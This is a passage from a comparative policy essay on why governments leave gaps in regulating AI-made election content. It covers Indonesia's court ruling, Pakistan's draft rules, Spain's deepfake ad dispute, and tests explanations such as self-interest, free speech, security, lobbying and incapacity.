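Indonesia's limit came from its Constitutional Court, after a lawyer, Gugum Ridho Putra, filed a case in 2023 against parts of the election law. The law defines campaigning partly as presenting a candidate's "self-image". On 2 January 2025 the court ruled that any photo or picture used for this purpose must be original and recent. The ruling, as quoted in Literasi Hukum's *Constitutional Court Decisions*, also requires it to be free of excessive manipulation with the help of AI. The court's *AI-Enhanced 'Personal Image' Pictures Violate Principles of 'Confidential' and 'Honest'*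 (2025) explains that heavily altered pictures mislead voters and make it harder for them to reach an informed decision, which harms both the voters and the quality of democracy.

The court ruled almost eleven months after the election and ten weeks after Prabowo took office, so the decision did not hurt the winners. It does bind them at the next election, when a sitting president who campaigned again with a cuddly cartoon image would risk a complaint.

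The court's record makes it hard to call this a simple case of judges restraining power. In October 2023 it created an exception to the minimum age for candidates that allowed Gibran, then 36, to stand. The chief justice at the time, Anwar Usman, was Gibran's uncle by marriage, and an ethics panel removed him from that post a few weeks later. In April 2024 the court rejected the losing candidates' challenges to the result. Both rulings favoured the family that held power, and the court limited that family's campaign methods at a time when the presidency was not at stake.

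The ruling is also narrow. It restricts only how candidates flatter themselves in the pictures they publish. The words it adds to the law don't cover a fake video of an opponent, which is what legislators in most other countries worry about. The court also didn't say how much manipulation is "excessive", although almost every campaign portrait has been retouched with software to smooth skin and whiten teeth, and much of that software now uses AI.

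Verfassungsblog's *Banning AI for Political Campaigns* (2025) describes the Indonesian court's decision as unimaginable from the constitutional courts of Germany or the United States, and relates it to Indonesian culture. An American judge would probably ask why the state should choose which portrait a candidate may use. Indonesia's constitution requires honest elections, which gives the court a basis for its ruling that the First Amendment doesn't provide.

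Indonesia's election commission, KPU, and its election supervisory agency, Bawaslu, are responsible for checking campaign posters against the court's interpretation. Hadi and Gandryani (2025), writing in the Indonesian parliament's law journal that November, found that the country still had no specific rule on AI in elections. They suggested regulations that the two bodies could use as models for technical rules and an ethical code. The president's coalition holds most of the seats in parliament and could have passed a law at any time since it took office, so the delay is at least consistent with strategic non-regulation. But the next presidential election isn't due until 2029, so there is little urgency, and a parliament with no election for three years would probably be slow in any case.

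### Pakistan

The most famous use of campaign AI in Pakistan helped Imran Khan, whom the state was trying to keep quiet. Khan, prime minister until parliament removed him in 2022, had been in prison since August 2023, and his party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), could hardly hold a rally. At an online rally in December 2023, the party played a speech in his cloned voice over old footage of him, using a script based on notes he had passed to his lawyers. It made a victory speech the same way after the general election of 8 February 2024, and labelled the speeches as AI-made.

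The voice was artificial, but the message was Khan's, and listeners knew how the party had produced it. This was persuasion by any sensible definition, but a ban like South Korea's would have made it a crime if the clone was realistic enough. Other people used the same technology against the party, faking a recording in which Khan appeared to call for a boycott of the vote.

Candidates backed by PTI had to run as independents after the Election Commission took away the party's symbol, a cricket bat. They still won more seats than any other group, but their rivals formed the government. This history affects how people in PTI will read any rule the commission writes.

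In October 2026 the Election Commission proposed 12 amendments to its codes of conduct, according to The Express Tribune's *ECP proposes rule amendments to curb AI misuse during polls* (2026). Geo News' *ECP warns political parties against using AI, deepfakes to deceive voters* (2026) describes the main provisions:

- Parties, candidates and their supporters may not spread AI-made material that is likely to deceive voters about whether it is real, or that misrepresents what somebody said or did.
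- Campaign material that AI has generated or substantially altered needs a clear and conspicuous label. Robocalls and voice-cloned messages must disclose the AI at the start.
- Campaigns may not use bots or automated accounts to fake likes, comments, followers or trends.
- Campaigns must keep records of all their AI-made content and give the commission full details on request.
- Journalists and social media influencers must label such content too. Media organisations and platforms must remove or relabel it promptly when a regulator tells them to.

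The commission asked for comments by 20 November. On paper, the rules are among the more complete anywhere, and their ban on fake engagement applies to covert influence operations, which South Korea's law barely covers. Khan's labelled speeches would apparently remain legal.

Other parts of the draft look more like protection for the state. Its ban on false or defamatory deepfakes covers candidates and party leaders, but also judges, the armed forces and other state officials, who are not standing for election. The Express Tribune reports that the version for the media extends to fabricated content meant to ridicule them. Pakistan's army has intervened in politics for most of the country's history, and PTI's central complaint is that the generals brought Khan down. A satirist who puts invented words in a general's mouth would break the code, even though the generals' influence is one of the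 main election issues. Codes for parties, the media and observers also do not cover influence operations that the army itself might run.

The duty to keep records is reasonable where officials leave the opposition alone. If PTI made another speech for Khan, it might have to give the commission full details of how it did so.

Three agencies would watch for unlabelled material in the media: the broadcasting regulator, a new social media authority and the National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency. In June 2025, at the cyber crime agency's request, a court in Islamabad ordered YouTube to block 27 channels for allegedly spreading anti-state content. They included the channels of Khan, his party and several well-known journalists. A higher court suspended the order for some of the journalists soon afterwards. The fear that Pakistan's authorities will use content rules against critics is therefore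 based on what they have already tried to do under a different law.

Deepfakes did circulate in Pakistan in 2024, and the party they hurt was in opposition, which supports the case for the draft rules. An honest commission would have good reason to write most of these provisions. Pakistan has already punished PTI without new rules, so it doesn't need them for that. The commission could easily show that it has voters in mind by dropping the armed forces and the judiciary from the list of protected people.

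### Spain

Spain's Socialist government, in office since 2018, faced an early general election on 29 November 2026. In October the main opposition, the conservative People's Party (PP), posted a video in which AI-made versions of people linked to the Socialists cheerfully admitted to paying for sex and taking kickbacks. Its refrain was that if such things are for lefties, then the speaker is a lefty. A fake Begoña Gómez, the wife of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez, talked about getting a university post thanks to her husband's job, and a fake José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, a former prime minister, talked about hiding jewellery in a safe. Both lines refer to real investigations, and Gómez and Zapatero deny wrongdoing. The video was labelled as AI-made in tiny, almost transparent letters and had nearly two million views within days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Spain's People's Party Posts AI Deepfake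 Ad of Socialist-Linked Figures* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report.

Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation, called the video "a colossal lie" and said that anyone unused to AI could easily take it for real. Borja Sémper of the PP replied that everyone could see it was a way of exposing hypocrisy. A viewer who hears several politicians confess in turn to a rhyming refrain will probably recognise a joke. But a ten-second clip of Gómez alone, without the notice, would look much more like evidence, and people forward clips. The party defended the video as satire and then posted more (Sky TG24's *Deep fake in campagna elettorale, la mossa inedita dei popolari* (2026)).

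The people it showed, and their party, tried three official routes.

| Who complained | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Socialist party | Central Electoral Board | Rejected on 19 November |
| Leire Díez, a former party member | Civil court in Madrid | Court summoned the PP to conciliation |
| Begoña Gómez | Court in Madrid | Judge declined to hear the complaint, reported on 3 December |

The electoral board found that the video did not breach the transparency required of parties, so it saw no reason to grant the Socialists' request to send it to prosecutors. At the same session it opened proceedings against Miguel Tellado, a senior PP politician, for asking for votes outside the permitted period (Aduriz (2026), in *La Junta Electoral abre expediente a Tellado*), so it was not simply siding with the opposition. The judge in Gómez's case, María de Torres, found no sign of harassment and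 noted that Gómez had gone on taking part in the Socialist campaign, according to Rodríguez Corchado (2026), in *Revés judicial a Begoña Gómez*. De Torres treated the video as political criticism and therefore as free expression, even though it attributed to Gómez a sentence she never said (Barrionuevo (2026), in *El juzgado inadmite la denuncia de Begoña Gómez contra el PP*). Most of the nine legal experts consulted by the newspaper El País had also thought the video lawful, given its label and satirical tone.

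Indian police and judges acted within days against the Congress party's labelled joke about Modi and his mother. In Spain, the prime minister's wife appeared in a much harsher video, and neither the board nor the judge gave her a remedy, so if the Spanish rules were meant to protect those in power, they failed to do so in her case.

Spain's government had wanted stronger rules. In March 2025 it approved a draft law to enforce the EU's AI Act in Spain. The draft made it an offence to leave a deepfake unlabelled and put the electoral board in charge of supervising AI systems that affect democratic processes. This was 19 months before the PP's video, so the Socialists didn't come up with the idea in response to it. But as the commentator Guadián (2026) observed in late October, Spanish law still hadn't settled who would supervise compliance and punish violations. The government could have moved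 faster if it had treated the matter as urgent, though Sánchez had no majority of his own and struggled to pass laws. The EU's duty to label deepfakes already applied by the time of the campaign, but its requirements are lighter for evident satire.

The draft probably would not have stopped the video, which carried a label. A minimum size for the lettering would have changed more, but it would also have annoyed the makers of genuine parody, as California's oversized label did.

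The Socialists lost the election. With nearly all the votes counted, they had 116 of the 350 seats and right-wing parties had 184, according to People's Daily's *Spain's right-wing parties win parliamentary majority as vote counting nears completion* (2026). The video can't have contributed much to the right's win. The PP was ahead in most polls when it came out, and the party lost a little ground, which the growth of the far-right Vox made up for (Euronews' *Spain's Popular Party wins election, secures majority with far-right Vox* (2026)). It is unclear whether the video lost the PP those votes or kept it from losing more.

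In Spain, bills lapse when parliament dissolves for an election, so the winners will now decide whether to revive the plan. The PP's leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, began talks with Vox in early December on forming a government. His party has just used the tool successfully enough to repeat it, and it told the public that the tool was harmless. It will also soon have its own ministers, whom others could depict saying things they never said.

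## What the cases share and which explanations fit

The table gives each case one row, and its last column uses short names for the four signs that somebody chose to leave the gap. "Comparison" means the government already regulates something similar. "Notice" means a bill, request or complaint had brought the problem to officials' attention. "Gain" means the people who decided stood to benefit and could see that at the time. "Act" means a vote, clause or order can be traced to them.

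| Case | Form of non-regulation | Who gained | Stated reason | Signs of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US campaign advertisements | Opponents blocked federal rules; the enforcer lost its quorum | Mostly Republican campaigns, since 2025 | Free speech; no legal authority | Comparison, notice, act; the gain came later |
| US influence campaigns abroad | Law permits covert campaigns aimed at foreigners | Armed forces | Rivals do the same | Comparison, gain, act |
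| US purchased data | A ban passed the House but not the Senate | Police, intelligence and immigration agencies | Others can buy the same data | All four |
| EU AI Act | Exemptions for security services and, in part, police | Those services | National security belongs to member states | All four |
| Hungary | No rule on AI-made campaign videos | Fidesz | None known | Notice, gain |
| China | Rules bind companies and users far more than the state | Communist Party, police | National security, public interest | Comparison, gain, act |
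| India | Uneven enforcement | Whichever party runs the police | Public order, limits of existing powers | Comparison, notice, gain |
| South Korea | None: a ban before elections, labels otherwise | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Brazil | No statute; the electoral court wrote rules | Nobody clearly | None known | Notice |
| Indonesia | No statute; a court limited candidates' own pictures | The president's coalition | None known | Notice, gain |
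| Pakistan | Only draft rules, from October 2026 | Khan's party and its opponents | None known | Notice |
| Spain | The government's draft law never passed | The opposition PP | Satire, according to the PP | Notice |

All four signs appear together only for purchased data and for the EU's exemptions. Both gaps serve police forces and intelligence agencies rather than a party's campaign. Agencies have to ask politicians to protect their tools, which leaves a record in minutes and votes. Fidesz had the majority, the videos and the motive, but nobody in the party is known to have decided against a rule. Governments also seldom explain gaps like that one, since nobody has forced them to vote.

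### A party protecting its own tools

If governing parties leave gaps in regulation because the gaps help them, officials should treat the same conduct differently depending on who is responsible, and the pattern should reverse where the other side governs. India comes closest to this pattern. Police acted quickly against Congress where the BJP controlled them, and against the BJP where Congress did. The evidence is only five videos, but none of the other explanations would produce that reversal.

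Spain fits worst. The gap there hurt the governing Socialists, who had drafted a law that would have narrowed it.

The United States lies somewhere between the two. Republicans opposed federal rules before they had an advantage to protect, but they seem to value the tools now. Earlier in 2026, strategists told Reuters that AI-made advertisements appeared to be effective, according to The Express Tribune. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, then won his Senate race in Texas. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists responded to their party's losses by saying campaigns were still learning and had a lot left to try. Strategists who think this way would keep resisting a rule whether or not the advertisements had worked.

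*An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (Axios, 2026) reported that Democrats wanted to require disclosure if they won back Congress, which they have now done. Self-interest and principle both predict that a party will want such a rule while its rival buys most of the AI advertisements. Events will distinguish the two explanations only if Democratic campaigns start to buy as many and some of the rule's sponsors then lose interest.

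### Conviction about free speech

People who sincerely object to regulating political speech should do so even when it hurts their own side. Louisiana is a small example. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counted 20 states with laws on AI-made election content by November 2024. Louisiana was the only state where a governor had vetoed such a bill. The governor, Republican Jeff Landry, cited the First Amendment. Less than two years later, an AI-made advertisement attacked a candidate in Louisiana's Republican Senate primary, so the veto left his own party's candidates exposed to such ads.

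Among the cases in the table, free speech best explains the federal refusals of 2023 and 2024, because they came before the party's advantage. Court rulings also support this explanation, since judges have struck down deepfake laws in both Hawaii and California, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Both states then turned to rules that don't single out elections. California's AI Transparency Act, part of which took effect on 3 August 2026, requires disclosure of AI-generated images whatever their subject. A member of Congress whose only worry was political speech could support a similar law.

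This explanation fits Hungary worst. The party that left its own videos alone had outlawed Pride marches a year earlier.

### Security needs

If security requires a regulatory gap, governments across the political spectrum should support it, and it should survive a change of government. It should also be no wider than the threat. The EU's exemption fits these criteria best. Nine governments backed it in 2022, and the services it protects outlast any of them. But it is wider than necessary because it also covers the companies that supply those services.

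American resistance to a ban on data purchases has lasted through two administrations, which also suggests a security motive, though the security case for buying data is weaker. The argument that rivals leave the Pentagon no choice is hard to reconcile with the closure of the civilian offices that tracked those rivals.

The security explanation fits India's handling of "Assam without BJP" least well. Police worried about disorder would probably not have acted more slowly against it than against a joke about the prime minister's mother.

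### Industry lobbying

Governments may also leave a gap because companies have persuaded them to, which researchers call regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A gap that merely suits an industry doesn't count, and the influence is usually harder to prove than the harm to the public interest.

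More than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, reported working on AI issues in 2025, up nearly 170 per cent in three years, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) puts their earnings from this work at almost $130 million for the year.

Public Citizen, which also filed the deepfake petition, argues in *Generative Influence* that the surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. The number of lobbyists can't establish that, because it includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles even once, such as someone who asked Congress about diagnostic software on behalf of a hospital chain. Software and services companies account for only 30 per cent of the lobbyists.

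*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how companies influence regulation. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to collect news reports and sort the methods companies use into 27 mechanisms in five categories, including lobbying, private meetings, sponsoring research and evading existing laws. Two researchers then independently labelled each of 100 news articles and settled their disagreements by discussion.

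The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that the experts had collected. The other 75 were Reuters stories from a search covering the period around the EU's final talks on the AI Act and three international AI summits. The search returned 24,629 results, which the researchers narrowed by source, keywords and relevance before sampling.

They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 of the 100 articles contained none. Apart from shaping public debate, the most common category was evading existing laws, such as those on privacy, copyright and competition. Nearly half the articles also contained an argument justifying the influence. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15. In eight articles, officials had adopted the industry's framing and the argument was about competitiveness.

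Lobbying appeared in 10 of the experts' 25 articles (40 per cent) but only 2 of the 75 Reuters stories (3 per cent). The experts had collected articles about capture, so they found more of it. The Reuters figure is probably too low, since lobbyists do much of their work in private and a news agency reports only some of it. The labelling also involved a lot of judgement. Before they talked, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether it changes what governments do. The study is a good catalogue of what to look for in a particular case, but it can't show that lobbying caused any of the gaps in the table.

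The R Street Institute argues nearly the opposite, that large firms want regulation because it keeps rivals out. It relies on the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists", named after bans on selling alcohol, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from. In the AI version, safety advocates supply the moral argument, and established companies get rules whose costs fall hardest on small competitors. The institute thinks large firms are strongly tempted to seek such rules because competition is fierce, with the quality-adjusted price of generative AI down about 80 per cent since 2023.

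The theory would explain too much regulation better than too little. It offers a motive, but the institute doesn't cite an AI rule that a large company obtained this way. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts in early 2024, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought the idea made no sense when training a model costs a billion dollars, because that cost already keeps rivals out.

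AI companies have since spent money on both sides of the fight over regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, that had backing from OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. Anthropic funded the other side. It also lobbied Congress on AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois. The industry therefore doesn't have a single position for a government to adopt.

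The money didn't reliably buy results either. Groups linked to the two companies spent over $23 million for and against Alex Bores, a New York legislator behind the state's AI law who was running for Congress, according to WYSU (2026). Bores came second in the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law but hadn't attracted the same attacks. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost in November. The groups had already begun to change tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

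Rules on election deepfakes advanced throughout these years. According to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, 31 states had passed such laws by July 2026, though courts have delayed some of them. AI companies therefore mostly failed to stop these laws, if they wanted to.

Lobbying best explains the EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk systems. Birhane and colleagues say the European Commission uncritically took up the industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act before the Act was fully in force. One of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed pointed out that 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior Commission figures held in 2023 were with industry. The national authorities were also unprepared, so the companies had less resistance to overcome. Lobbying explains the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic least well, because a company asked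 for a limit on surveillance and the government punished it.

### Incapacity

Some governments may want rules but be unable to write or enforce them. If so, the gaps in their regulation should affect all parties alike and shrink as officials learn.

The speed of AI's development, a common complaint, can explain why a law is late or clumsy, but not why one legislature acts and another doesn't. American campaigns went from almost no AI-made advertisements to $187 million worth in two years, and any definition drafted in 2019 was bound to look dated by then. But 15 of the 20 states in the R Street Institute's count passed their laws in 2024 alone, and in 13 of the 20, more than 90 per cent of lawmakers voted in favour. Congress faced the same technology during the same months but did not act.

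Lack of expertise is a better explanation, especially for poor enforcement. Grantmakers at a technology foundation told Wei and colleagues that Facebook had been able to let advertisers target housing ads by race for years because "the enforcement community didn't understand what was happening". They added that each year without enforcement made the next seem more normal. Lawmakers have a similar problem, since companies know far more about their own systems and can choose which facts to share.

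Agencies can also lose expertise. According to Greenwood, the Federal Election Commission estimated that it lost about 229 years of institutional knowledge through departures in the 2026 financial year. A restored quorum will therefore have less experienced staff to work through its backlog.

Tech Policy Press compared 18 state laws on manipulated campaign media and called them largely symbolic, with no apparent prosecutions in the most recent elections. The lack of prosecutions may not mean that states are unable to enforce these laws. Thirteen of the 20 laws the R Street Institute counted carry only civil penalties, so prosecutors could not bring criminal charges under them. The person in the deepfake usually has to sue. Counting lawsuits and finding out why candidates don't bring them would be a better test of whether these laws work.

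The remaining difficulty is that nobody has a good definition of manipulation. A statute that banned "manipulative" political messages would require officials to judge whether a voter understood what was being done to her, and the EU's ban shows how many conditions such a rule needs to be workable. The states mostly avoided the problem by regulating something narrower. Their laws apply to content that is "materially deceptive", that was made to injure a candidate or influence an election, or that appears within 60 or 90 days of the vote.

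Other rules don't depend on a definition of manipulation. Brazil requires campaign chatbots to identify themselves as artificial, and a judge can check whether they did. Colorado and Utah require disclosure of details such as who created a deepfake, when, and how they edited it, according to Axios. A government that can't define manipulation can still require people to disclose who is speaking and whether the speaker is a machine. The difficulty of defining manipulation is therefore a poor reason to have no disclosure rule, though it is a good reason not to ban covert persuasion outright.

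Spain fits this explanation best, although its government lacked votes more than skill. China fits it worst, because its identity checks and hidden labels probably already let the police trace who made a video.

### What separates the cases

In Hungary, Indonesia and Washington, the side that used AI most visibly in campaigns also controlled the legislature, and none of the three passed a national law on AI in campaigns. India did write rules, but the governing side benefited from how the police applied them. South Korea's Assembly passed its ban when its largest party was the one whose candidate "AI Yoon" had mocked. Whether the most visible user of AI controls the legislature therefore predicts fairly well who will write a rule, though in Washington the opposition to rules came first.

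A governing party's expectation of losing is a much weaker predictor. Yoon's party accepted the ban a few months before a heavy defeat, and former Republican election commissioners pressed for a working regulator after their party lost the Senate. But Fidesz did nothing while it trailed in the polls, and the BJP gave officials stronger removal powers after losing its outright majority. Ginsburg's insurance argument may still be right about parties that know they are losing, but many don't know or don't believe it.

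An independent court or electoral body seems to matter most, because it stops the people who gain from a gap in regulation from deciding whether the gap is lawful. A Brazilian party can take a rival's AI-made video to an electoral judge, while the Congress party in Assam took its complaint to police who answered to the BJP. Independence doesn't always lead to more regulation, however, since American judges have struck down deepfake laws.

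The last condition is whom the tool targets. When the targets are Americans, as with campaign deepfakes and purchased data, somebody in Congress writes a bill, and opponents have to block it in public. The Pentagon's campaigns abroad have faced no comparable bill. The people they deceive can't vote in American elections, and few Americans see the posts. Of all the gaps, this one comes closest to what Bachrach and Baratz described, where an issue never comes up for a decision, so the military has little need to defend it.

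Comparing the cases can't isolate the effect of any one condition, because there are only 12 cases and the four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways.

### A sample that suspicion chose

Most of the 12 cases also involve a suspected motive. That suspicion led journalists and researchers to look into them, which is why they are on the list. It was therefore close to guaranteed that most rows where a government left a gap would list someone who gained, so this pattern can't count as evidence that gains cause gaps. Birhane and colleagues saw the same effect when lobbying showed up proportionally 15 times as often in articles collected by experts as in the Reuters stories.

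The list also leaves out two kinds of country. In some, nobody regulates AI manipulation tools and nobody in power uses them, perhaps because the country is poor or its campaigns still rely on posters and rallies. Those countries would support incapacity or lack of interest as explanations. In others, the government hid its choice so well that no minutes leaked and no reporter asked about it. Those would support self-interest. It is impossible to say which group is larger. The United States fills three rows partly because its committees publish their votes.

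Comparisons within a single case depend less on how the cases were chosen. That choice could not have guaranteed that Indian police would go after whichever party their own government opposed, or that the House Rules Committee would vote three times on the same amendment and two members would switch sides. Those details are better evidence than the number of cases that fit an explanation.

For a fairer test, a researcher could follow every bill on election deepfakes from its introduction to its outcome, and only then look at who had been using the tools. This is nearly possible already for the American states, because Public Citizen's *Tracker* lists bills that stalled or changed as well as those that passed. In Alaska, for example, legislators removed the provision on election deepfakes from a bill that passed both chambers, and a researcher could find out who proposed the deletion.

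In this less selective sample, the R Street Institute found that by November 2024 ten of the states with laws had Democratic control, eight had Republican control, and two had a Republican legislature and a Democratic governor. Democrats controlled fewer states, so they had legislated at a higher rate. The difference can't have come from a party protecting an advantage, because neither party was then spending much on AI-made advertisements. It fits the parties' general attitudes to regulation better. Republican campaigns have since taken a large lead in this spending, and about 11 more states have passed laws. If Republican legislatures have become slower to act since 2025 while Democratic ones have not, that would support the self-interest explanation.
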